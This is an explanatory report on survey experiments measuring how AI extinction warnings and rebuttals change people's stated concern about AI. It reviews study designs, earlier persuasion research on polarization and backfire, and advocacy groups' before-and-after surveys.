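# Survey experiments on how AI extinction arguments and rebuttals shift public concern

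## The question and how an answer would look

The survey experiments in this report measure how people's concern about artificial intelligence (AI) changes after they read or watch extinction arguments, rebuttals, or both. An extinction argument is a reason to think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, and a rebuttal, or counterargument, is a reason to doubt this. Researchers often ask for respondents' p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control, though each study words the question differently.

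Only a small number of such studies have appeared since 2023, and few of them randomized which message each participant saw. The others are weaker evidence of a message's effect, so it is worth checking whether each study was randomized. All of the results measure what people say they believe, not whether the extinction arguments are correct.

### The dispute over extinction warnings

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to its short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice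 concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that industry and governments should confront the risk to human existence while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use.

Critics answered within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on fast.ai, asked why extinction should come first when a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who disputes the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), reports that it compared extinction warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that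 draws attention away from the real issues, and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care as harms that AI already causes, and urged the public and regulators not to fall for what they regard as a corporate maneuver. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that such warnings from AI companies were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

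The usual reply is that people can worry about two things at once. Price argues that sensible regulation must address both short-term and long-term risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise held that taking doomsday risks seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms, which AI already causes or is close to causing. This leaves open whether people actually do hold both concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi called the critics' claim the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it in randomized experiments with news headlines.

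A survey can test only part of the critics' claim. Hanna and Bender complain that industry research misdirects regulators' attention, but an experiment on members of the public cannot measure what regulators prioritize. The ethicists whose paper features in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* objected that talk of distant disasters shifts the public's focus, which is easier to test.

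People who come across an extinction warning often come across a rebuttal too, and it is unclear whether reading both narrows the gap in concern between worried and unworried people, widens it or leaves it unchanged. Some warnings may also make people less worried, and some rebuttals may make them more worried.

### Four patterns of opinion change

Moderation means that people who started far apart end up closer together after reading the same material. Attitude polarization means that people who started on opposite sides end up further apart. Parallel updating means that people with different starting views move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. The political scientist Alexander Coppock pictures parallel updating as two lines on a graph with the same slope but different heights (Coppock 2021, a draft of his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*).

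Suppose six readers give a p(doom) of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50 percent, for an average of 30. All six then read the same two texts, one arguing that AI could cause extinction and one arguing that it will not.

| | The three who began at 10 | The three who began at 50 | Average of all six | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 10 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Moderation | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
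| Attitude polarization | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Parallel updating | 15 | 55 | 35 | 40 |

The average change cannot show whether people polarized. The average is 30 both when the gap between the groups has halved and when it has grown by half, so a study that reported only the average change would record zero in both cases. A change in the average doesn't show that the groups updated in parallel either. If the low group stayed at 10 and the high group rose to 60, the average would again be 35, but the gap would have widened to 50.

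Researchers need to know where each reader started or, failing that, how widely the answers spread. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) uses the spread as a partial test in experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. It measures spread by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. For the six readers, the standard deviation is 20 points at the start, 10 after moderation, 30 after polarization and 20 after parallel updating. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that the test can mislead, because answers also spread out when everyone moves in the same direction but some people move further than others.

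A message backfires when it moves a group of people, on average, against the direction it argues for. The term applies only to one-sided messages, because a balanced pair of texts has no single direction to go against. If the six readers saw only the extinction argument and each became five points less worried, they would end at 5, 5, 5, 45, 45 and 45. The message would have backfired with everyone but polarized no one, because the gap would still be 40 points. An extinction argument that raised the low group from 10 to 12 and the high group from 50 to 70 would widen the gap to 58 points without backfiring.

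Published definitions of backfire vary. Coppock uses the word only for information that has a positive effect on some people and a negative effect on others, which would exclude the first of those two cases. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) define backfire from factual corrections as an increase in a person's belief in the misconception that the correction was meant to fix. They also report a debate over whether the effect exists.

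Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic show the different patterns. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten randomized experiments run between 2020 and 2022 with 85,191 American respondents. In October 2020, the researchers asked people whether they would take a vaccine and told some of them that President Trump had endorsed it. The endorsement lowered the share who intended to take it by about 9 points overall. Intentions fell among Democrats and rose among strong Republicans, which the researchers describe as polarization by party. In the spring of 2021, they tested endorsements from Presidents Biden and Obama on people who were still unvaccinated. These backfired without polarization, lowering intentions by 9.7 points for Biden and 10.9 for Obama, with little difference between the parties. Telling people which mask rule the Centers for Disease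 Control and Prevention recommended in June 2021 raised support for the rule by 6 points, with about the same change among Democrats and Republicans.

Coppock distinguishes endorsements by a party or politician from facts and arguments, although many real messages mix the two. The Center for AI Safety statement also mixes them, but it is a single sentence that gives no reasons, and much of its influence came from its signatories. A study that shows people the statement may be measuring their trust in scientists and technology executives as much as their response to an argument.

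Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered at the same moment both with and without the message, so researchers have to infer individual shifts from group averages. Guess and Coppock conclude that this evidence is lopsided. If a group moves against the message on average, at least some of its members must have done so, but a few members may also have moved against it when the average moves toward it.

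### Before-and-after designs and random assignment

One of the two common designs in this research is the before-and-after design, in which the same people answer a question, read a message and answer again, with no comparison group that saw something else. This design is cheap, and it records each person's starting point, so researchers can see whether worried and unworried readers moved closer together. But answers can change for reasons unrelated to the content of the message. People may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. They may think harder the second time because the first question made them curious, or read something in the news if days pass between the two. Answers also contain measurement error, which can make extreme views appear to have softened when nothing has changed.

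A between-subjects experiment randomly assigns people to different messages, or to no message, and compares the groups' answers. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, showed one group headlines about existential threats, a second group headlines about immediate dangers and a third group headlines about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Random assignment means the groups start out alike, on average, in age, politics and earlier worry about AI, and also in characteristics that nobody thought to measure. News events and the strain of filling in a questionnaire affect every group alike. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

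Random assignment does not by itself reveal polarization. A researcher who asks about p(doom) only after the message cannot group readers by their initial views, and has to rely on the spread of answers or a proxy such as party membership. A stronger design measures initial views and then randomizes the message. Guess and Coppock surveyed people first, invited them back, and only then randomized what they would see, which let them estimate the effects separately for supporters and opponents of a policy. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a study of vaccine myths, similarly took measurements before the correction, straight after it and a week later, and included a comparison group that received no correction.

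### The four-group test

An experiment needs four randomly assigned groups to test what happens when people read both sides. One reads only the extinction argument, one only the counterargument, one both, and one neither. Suppose the average p(doom) afterwards is as follows.

| | No counterargument | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| **No extinction argument** | 30 | 27 |
| **Extinction argument** | 40 | 33 |

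The extinction argument alone raises average concern by 10 points, and the counterargument alone lowers it by 3. If the two effects added up, people who read both texts would average 37. In this invented case they average 33, so the counterargument lowers concern by 7 points among people who have just read the extinction argument, but by only 3 among people who have not. People who read both texts are still 3 points more worried than people who read neither.

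If any group is missing, the experiment can't support one of those conclusions. An experiment with only the group that sees the argument and the group that sees both sides would show the drop from 40 to 33. A reader might then think that seeing both sides calms people, when it raised their concern from 30 to 33. An experiment without a group that sees only the counterargument would miss the possibility that a rebuttal introduces the idea of extinction to people who had never considered it.

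Psychologists have looked for that effect in fact-checking. An experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* had the same four groups: no exposure, a false claim only, a fact-check only, and the claim with the fact-check. The main hypothesis was that a week later, people who had seen only the fact-check would lean more towards the false claim than people who had seen nothing. The researchers waited a week because they expected people to remember the correction well at first but less well by then. An AI experiment that measures concern only right after people finish reading would miss such a delayed effect.

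An experiment with four groups can show the average effect of reading both sides. To show whether readers also polarized, it has to measure their concern beforehand and, within each group, compare those who began with low concern to those who began with high concern. This splits participants into eight sets, so the sample has to be large.

### Preregistration, intervals and multiple tests

Preregistration means filing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, so readers can tell predictions from patterns noticed afterwards.

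A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The 9.7-point drop after Biden's endorsement has an interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, which is fairly strong evidence of a drop but leaves its size uncertain.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. That probability is the P value. It depends heavily on sample size, and Coppock warns that in a very large experiment, even a trivially small difference can be significant. The rule also produces false alarms when researchers run many tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three experiments, and even if none of the effects were real, three or four of the tests would be expected to pass the 5% mark by luck. Corrections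 for multiple tests set a stricter standard to allow for this. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, one group's answers were more spread out than the comparison group's, which is a possible sign of polarization. The difference had a P value of 0.04, but it was no longer significant under any of the three standard corrections they tried.

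## What experiments on other disputes found when people read both sides

Psychologists and political scientists were testing how people respond to two-sided evidence decades before anyone did so with AI extinction arguments. They mostly used political disputes such as the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage. The best-known study reported attitude polarization, and it shaped what later researchers expected. In 2018, Guess and Coppock described an emerging consensus that attempts to persuade people or correct their mistakes can often backfire.

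### The Stanford death-penalty study

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) starts from the idea that people with strong opinions accept agreeable evidence at face value and examine disagreeable evidence critically. If this "biased assimilation" happens, supporters and opponents of a policy who read the same mixed evidence should each find more support for their own side, and their views should move further apart.

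According to an appendix by Guess and Coppock, who repeated the study in 2014, the original researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class about capital punishment, then picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding that it does not.

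The students first saw a card with one study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the study's method and what critics thought was wrong with it. The students rated how good and how convincing the study was, wrote an essay explaining their ratings, and again rated the change in their views. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

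Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each gave a higher quality rating to the study that agreed with them. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

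But when students had seen only the results, both sides reported moving in the direction of the evidence. After the pro-deterrence result, supporters of capital punishment became more favorable to it by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4. After the opposite result, supporters became less favorable by 0.7 points and opponents by 0.9. Each side moved further after the result it liked, so a small gap was already opening. Opponents reported becoming less favorable in response to the pro-deterrence study only after they had read its details and criticisms and written about them. If these reports are accurate, much of the polarization came from scrutinizing the studies.

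In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, did more to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

Guess and Coppock point out, however, that people can update their beliefs even when they think the evidence is poor. An opponent of the death penalty might give a pro-deterrence study a low rating and still become slightly less sure that executions have no effect on crime. So the ratings don't show how reading the studies affected people's views, though they are good evidence that people judge studies by the views they already hold.

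### Reported change and measured change

The Stanford researchers asked students to report how much their own views had changed. A student who has just written an essay attacking a study may say "I am now more opposed" when they only mean that they are opposed. To avoid this problem, later researchers asked people for their views on the policy before and after the reading and calculated the difference.

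Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. They found substantial biased assimilation, which correlated with the attitude change people reported. On capital punishment, the reported changes showed polarization, which was generally stronger among people with extreme views. Guess and Coppock count this work among several replications of the Stanford study, including one on climate change, and say that no replication that measured attitude change directly found polarization.

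In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao were slightly more favorable to the original claim, concluding that polarization does happen when people examine mixed evidence, but not often. They also argued that earlier researchers had counted too much as polarization. In their view, people polarize when they go from a moderate view to an extreme one, while those who go from neutral to moderate are only working out a position. For example, two people who both start at 4 on a seven-point scale and finish at 3 and 5 have moved apart, but neither had a side to begin with. Kuhn and Lao also offered data suggesting that just thinking about the topic produces the changes seen in such studies. If so, some of the effect that researchers credit to the evidence would appear without it.

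The strongest later case for polarization is Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), which measured attitudes directly. Participants read arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. They rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger and argued against the others. When they could choose what to read, they favored sources on their own side. Participants' attitudes were more extreme afterwards, especially if they knew a lot about politics or had strong views at the start.

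Taber and Lodge explain this by the speed of emotional reactions. In Guess and Coppock's summary of their theory, people make a snap judgment and then rationalize it, and when their views are challenged, they may search for support in memory or elsewhere. However, Taber and Lodge's main evidence of polarization compares the same people before and after, so it has the weaknesses of any study with that design.

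### Randomized experiments with both sides

Guess and Coppock argue that the Stanford study's main flaw was that it had no comparison group, because all 48 students saw both studies. For their own death-penalty experiment, they recruited people online who clearly supported or opposed capital punishment and randomly assigned each of them a pair of invented studies. Each study favored deterrence, went against it, or was inconclusive, and the pairs covered all six combinations of these results. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the published size of the final sample to 686 people.

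Of these, 118 read one study for deterrence and one against, as the Stanford students had. Guess and Coppock first analyzed this group with the Stanford method, which relies on the changes that people reported. They also compared the group's final answers with those of people who had read two inconclusive studies, adjusting for initial views and other characteristics.

| Effect of reading one study on each side | Supporters | Opponents |
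|---|---|---|
| **Change reported by the 48 Stanford students** | | |
| Support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Belief that it deters crime | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| **Change reported by the 118 online participants** | | |
| Support for the death penalty | +2.6 | −3.1 |
| Belief that it deters crime | +2.8 | −3.5 |
| **The same 118 compared with readers of two inconclusive studies (seven-point scale)** | | |
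| Support for the death penalty | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Belief that it deters crime | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The self-reports show even larger polarization than the original ones did, but the randomized comparison shows none. Opponents who read the mixed evidence ended up believing in deterrence slightly more than opponents who read the inconclusive studies, and the difference among supporters was about the same. Only the difference among opponents is statistically significant, and inconclusive studies may also change people's minds, so the exact sizes don't mean much. Still, if the Stanford conclusion were right, the mixed evidence should have lowered opponents' belief in deterrence.

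The minimum-wage experiment has a better comparison group. Some of its 1,169 participants watched neutral videos about what state wage laws require. The others watched two persuasive videos, either both for a higher minimum wage, both against it, or one on each side. The presenters included Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, and Antony Davies, an economics professor who argued against an increase.

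People who saw one video from each side wanted a higher minimum wage than the neutral group did. After adjusting for earlier answers, the difference was 60 cents among people who had started out opposed, 46 cents among moderates and 49 cents among supporters. The three groups therefore moved in the same direction by similar amounts, although the estimate for moderates falls just short of statistical significance. Guess and Coppock warn that some videos mentioned specific wages, which may have influenced the amounts people typed in. After the same adjustments, seeing both videos had no clear effect in any of the three groups on how strongly people favored an increase.

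One result from this experiment could be a sign of polarization. In one of the four pairings of opposing videos, answers to both questions were significantly more spread out than in the neutral group. On the seven-point question about favoring an increase, the standard deviation was 2.1, compared with 1.6 in the neutral group. Some viewers may have moved against what they heard, or they may all have moved the same way by different amounts. The 46-to-60-cent increases favor the second explanation, but they pool all four pairings, so they can't rule out the first.

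The third experiment, on gun control, showed each person only one side, so it tests for backfire and not the effect of reading both. Guess and Coppock surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, when they expected backfire to be more likely. Neither message had a clear effect on an index of policy views. On a simple question about stricter gun laws, evidence that gun control does not work lowered support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favored such laws, but the researchers had not preregistered that analysis. The appendix reports one sign of backfire, among people who said gun control was not very important to them, but it disappears after correcting for multiple tests.

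Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock compared 24 estimates of how one-sided information affected supporters and opponents. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. In the minimum-wage and death-penalty experiments, the effects had weakened but were still present at least ten days later.

To look for a minority who moved against the information, the researchers also used a statistical model to estimate an effect for each participant from characteristics such as party and strength of opinion. It estimated that 93% of people moved in the direction of positive information and 77% in the direction of negative information. None of the estimated effects in the opposite direction was distinguishable from zero. The 93% figure changes each time the model runs, and *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports ten new runs that put it between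 97.7% and 99.6%.

All three experiments used fairly calm material, and participants could not choose which side to read. Guess and Coppock speculate that people's views might still move further apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other. They also note that outside an experiment, people may avoid arguments they dislike. Taber and Lodge's participants did this when they could choose what to read, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

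### Corrections and the backfire effect

The idea that messages can backfire is older than the Stanford study. A book on a 1940s American election campaign mentioned in passing "several boomerangs upon people who resented what they read or heard". Interest grew after 2010, when Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made conservatives more convinced that the weapons had been found.

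The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested the same kind of correction on many more issues, 52 in all, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They deliberately included polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely. No correction backfired. Guess and Coppock instead count one backfire across 36 issues, apparently from an earlier draft. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that people across the political spectrum would move at least partway towards the facts. People were especially willing to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side.

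Backfire in what people intend to do has held up better. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less likely to say they would vaccinate, and a 2015 study found the same effect. In the 2014 experiment, though, the correction did persuade people that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. An AI study that asks only for p(doom) could miss a similar backfire in people's support for regulation.

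These corrections are only loosely comparable to rebuttals of AI extinction arguments, because a correction usually replaces a false statement with a documented fact, while a rebuttal is normally another argument about the future. The minimum-wage videos are a closer match because they gave reasons for and against a policy.

### Competing frames

A rebuttal may also be much weaker or stronger than the argument it answers. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using experiments on urban growth and on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They showed people different combinations of strong and weak frames, which they had sorted using advance ratings. A frame is a message that emphasizes one consideration over others, such as free speech or public safety in the case of the rally.

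When people saw two strong frames on opposite sides, the effects tended to cancel out, and their opinions ended up close to those of people who had seen neither. A weak frame could backfire when it appeared next to a strong opposing one, because the comparison made its side look worse. A frame's strength mattered more than repetition, so hearing a weak frame twice did not make up for its weakness.

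Chong and Druckman's finding that opposing arguments cancel out applies only to average opinion. It therefore helps predict how far a rebuttal will bring average concern back down, but it is much less useful for predicting how far apart readers will be.

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

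### Predictions for an extinction argument and its rebuttal

The accounts make different predictions, which are easier to compare with numbers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a reader multiplies their initial odds by the strength of the new evidence. If one reader starts with a p(doom) of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and another starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1), an extinction argument that doubles the odds for both raises them to about 18% (2 to 9) and 67% (2 to 1). A rebuttal that then halves the odds returns them to 10% and 50%.

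| What the readers do | Reader who began at 10% | Reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the extinction argument | 18% | 67% |
| Read both and give both full weight | 10% | 50% |
| Read both but count only the text they agree with | 5% | 67% |
| Read both, and a weak rebuttal raises the odds by a further quarter | 22% | 71% |

The third row is an extreme version of biased assimilation. The reader who began at 10% halves their odds and ignores the extinction argument, while the reader who began at 50% raises their odds and ignores the rebuttal. Guess and Coppock note that Bayes' rule allows this polarization when people disagree about what the evidence means. Their randomized experiments give more support to the second row, where both readers respond to both texts. Both would then end up more worried than they began if the extinction argument were stronger than the rebuttal, and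 less worried if it were weaker.

The fourth row is Chong and Druckman's weak frame. Unlike the other rows, it predicts that people who read both texts end up more worried than people who read only the extinction argument.

Both readers in the first row give the argument the same weight, but the gap between them grows by more than 8 points because doubling the odds adds more percentage points at 50% than at 10%. A modest widening of the gap in p(doom) is therefore weak evidence of biased reading. It would be stronger evidence if the less worried reader became even less worried after reading both texts, compared with similar people who read neither.

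The 118 people in the death-penalty replication strongly preferred the study that agreed with them, but the randomized comparison did not show the two sides moving apart. Worried and unworried readers could likewise disagree sharply about how convincing an extinction argument is, even if it affects their concern in the same way. Asking them which text was more convincing would therefore not show whether reading both had moved the two groups apart.

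Timing should matter too. If a week passes between the texts, Chong and Druckman's results suggest that most people will end up closer to the position of the one they read last. Someone who reads the warning first and the rebuttal a week later should then be less worried than someone who reads them in the opposite order, unless the person who read the warning first thought hard about it at the time.

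## Before-and-after studies of people shown AI extinction warnings

The earliest studies of AI extinction arguments came from campaigners who wanted to know which articles and videos make people worry about AI. They measured how much concern participants expressed just after seeing a warning. Participants saw no rebuttal, so the campaigners could not test how people respond to both sides.

### The first study

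The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, published its first study in March 2023. Its author, Alexia Georgiadis, ran ten online surveys of 50 people each. Everyone in a survey read or watched the same news item and answered the same questions before and after. Three of the items were videos and seven were articles, according to *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), a post written on the group's behalf.

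The American participants answered in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Their items included a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a short explainer from Vox. The Dutch items were newspaper articles, one from AD and two from Trouw.

Participants ranked the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would cause it. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants (13 to 32 of the 50 people in each survey) either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list.

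Otto also reports that the effect was 4.8 percentage points larger for videos than for articles, 4.3 points larger for women than for men, and 3.0 points larger for people with a bachelor's degree than for others. The post doesn't make clear whether these figures are gaps between groups or the rises themselves, but only gaps fit the overall result, because the average rise could not have been 6.8 points if p(doom) had risen by 4.3 points among women and by less among men. The education gap has the weakest support. Its P value is described only as below 0.05, and Georgiadis also looked at age, country and field of work, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

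The advantage of video is hard to interpret because the items also differed in speaker, argument and length, and there was no Dutch video to compare with the Dutch articles. One item of each kind is also too few to show why the CNN segment did so well. Geoffrey Miller, a reader of the post, suggested that Hawking's reputation might explain it. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable results, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat.

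### The April 2023 follow-up

The Existential Risk Observatory then tested seven new items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. It added a question asking people to rate their concern about extinction from AI from 0 to 10, and also asked whether they trusted the outlet.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Rise in average p(doom), in points | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
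| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | over 80% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | over 80% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | over 80% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | over 80% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | over 80% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI pioneer's warning | 55% | about 4 | 0.9 |
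| Fox News video, on the White House response | 62% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that warnings from reputable outlets work better. The concern scores and the lists of extinction causes fit this. About 30% of the people shown a Fox News item named AI as a cause or moved it up their list, compared with 48% to 52% for The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky's article. But the p(doom) figures do not fit, because the Fox News video raised p(doom) about as much as The Economist did, and Barten and Yampolskiy's article raised it only as much as the Fox News article did.

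The outlets also carried different material. CNN and CNBC featured professors arguing for a pause, while the Fox News video covered the government's reaction to people's concerns. Researchers could isolate the effect of trust by giving everyone the same article and randomly varying the outlet's name. The participants may also have been unusually wary of Fox News. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and Peter Wildeford warned in a comment on the first study that Prolific users are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

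With samples of only 50, results could also differ a lot by chance. The difference between 52% and 48%, for example, is two people. The gap between 52% for The Economist and 30% for Fox News has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 41 percentage points, which doesn't account for these being the highest and lowest of seven results.

The averages may overstate how far a typical participant moved. CNN produced one of the largest rises in average p(doom) but one of the smallest rises in the median, the middle answer when answers are ranked. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that a few very high answers pulled up the average. If so, most CNN viewers changed their p(doom) by much less than 9 points, and answers became more varied.

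### Support for a moratorium

The same participants also answered questions about a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports the results. It gives the sample as 300 people but lists all seven surveys as having 50 people each, which would total 350.

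| Question | Before: yes | After: yes | Before: yes or maybe | After: yes or maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause? | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Should the government impose a pause if they don't? | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

Even after the warnings, fewer than half of the participants gave a clear yes. Support for a pause by labs was highest among people shown the CNN or CNBC items, which argued for a pause, at 54% each. People also said they were more likely than before to vote in a referendum on a pause. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rose by 1.5 points for CNN and for Yudkowsky's article, but by 0.1 for the Fox News article and 0.3 for the Fox News video.

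Fox News was also the exception on whether labs should pause, as fewer people said yes after seeing its report. This is the closest result to a backfire in the two studies, but the evidence is weak. In a survey of 50, two or three people changing their answers can produce a visible drop. A report about concern over AI also doesn't necessarily argue for a pause, so a fall in support may not count as a backfire. For instance, someone who learns that the White House is already responding might reasonably see less need for a pause.

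### Missing comparison groups and one-way coding

Neither study had a group that answered the questions twice without seeing a warning. Such a group would have been especially useful for interpreting the lists of extinction causes. Participants had estimated the chance of extinction from AI before they saw the warning, so they knew the survey was about AI when they wrote their second list. Some would probably have added AI to that list without the warning. Others may have added it because they had just spent several minutes on the subject or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

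In both studies, the researchers also measured responses only immediately after showing participants the item, so the results don't show whether the effects lasted. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Another problem is that the researchers counted only increases in concern as effects. They recorded an effect if a participant moved AI up the list or named it for the first time, but no effect if the participant moved it down or dropped it. They applied the same rule to changes in p(doom), so a person who went from 40% to 5% counted as unaffected.

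The headline range of 26% to 64% cannot reveal a backfire of any size, because this rule counts only the participants who became more worried. Suppose 20 people in a survey of 50 become more worried, 20 become less worried and 10 stay the same. The researchers would report that the message raised awareness among 40% of participants, the same figure they would report if the other 30 had all stayed the same.

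Vasco Grilo, another reader, raised this objection and suggested using the average change in probability. Otto replied that the full paper also reports average changes by country and survey. These are more informative because they account for people whose p(doom) fell. The average p(doom) rose in all seven surveys, so the follow-up items did not make people less worried on average. They could still have backfired among a smaller group, such as people who were already worried.

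The coding rule probably distorted the list results less than the p(doom) results. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organization that later asked a similar question in Britain, the Observatory originally found that about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch participants named AI before they saw any warnings. In a survey of 50, only about three to six people could therefore have moved AI down their list or dropped it, while anyone with a p(doom) above zero could have lowered it.

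The published summaries give averages and shares for whole surveys and for broad groups such as women and graduates. They don't show whether people who began with low and high estimates of p(doom) moved closer together or further apart, though the researchers could have compared these groups because they asked the question twice.

### Wilson's pilot study

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a small study, apparently from early 2025, in which 79% of participants said a short text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to one of four texts:

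- a summary of experts' warnings
- an explanation of how AI systems might pursue goals too literally
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company
- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI

Wilson recruited 80 participants through Prolific and 20 from his friends and family, who had heard him talk about AI risks for months and knew what he hoped to find. These 20 cannot account for most of the result. Even if all of them said they were more concerned, so did 59 of the 80 Prolific participants (74%). Participants took about three minutes on average to complete the whole survey, including answering the questions and entering payment details, so they spent less than that reading.

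The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Participants were asked about their concern only once, after reading the text, and the question was whether the text had affected their concern. They could choose "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five options were increases and only one was a decrease, so someone clicking at random would report greater concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more", which gives random clicking an average of 1. The actual average was 1.5. Only 2% of participants said they were less concerned, and they couldn't indicate whether they were slightly or much less concerned.

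Like the students in the Stanford death-penalty study, the participants judged how their own views had changed, which is weaker evidence than two separate measurements. A person who was already very worried may choose "much more concerned" to show that they found the text convincing, even if they would have given the same p(doom) before and after.

Wilson randomly assigned people to texts, which allows a fair comparison between the texts but not between reading a text and reading nothing, because every group read one. On average, concern rose most among people who read the story (1.88 points) and least among those who read the explanation of literal goals (1.24 points). A test across all four groups gave a P value of 0.18, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

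Wilson also reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228, calculated from the differences between the four groups. He interprets it as a moderate effect of the material on concern, but it measures how much the four texts differed in their effect on concern. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

### Awareness since 2022

The starting points in the first two studies are now out of date. The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking Americans to list three possible causes of extinction, without mentioning AI, and counts respondents as aware if they name AI, robots or computers. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) gives the full series of results.

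| Survey | Named AI without a prompt |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

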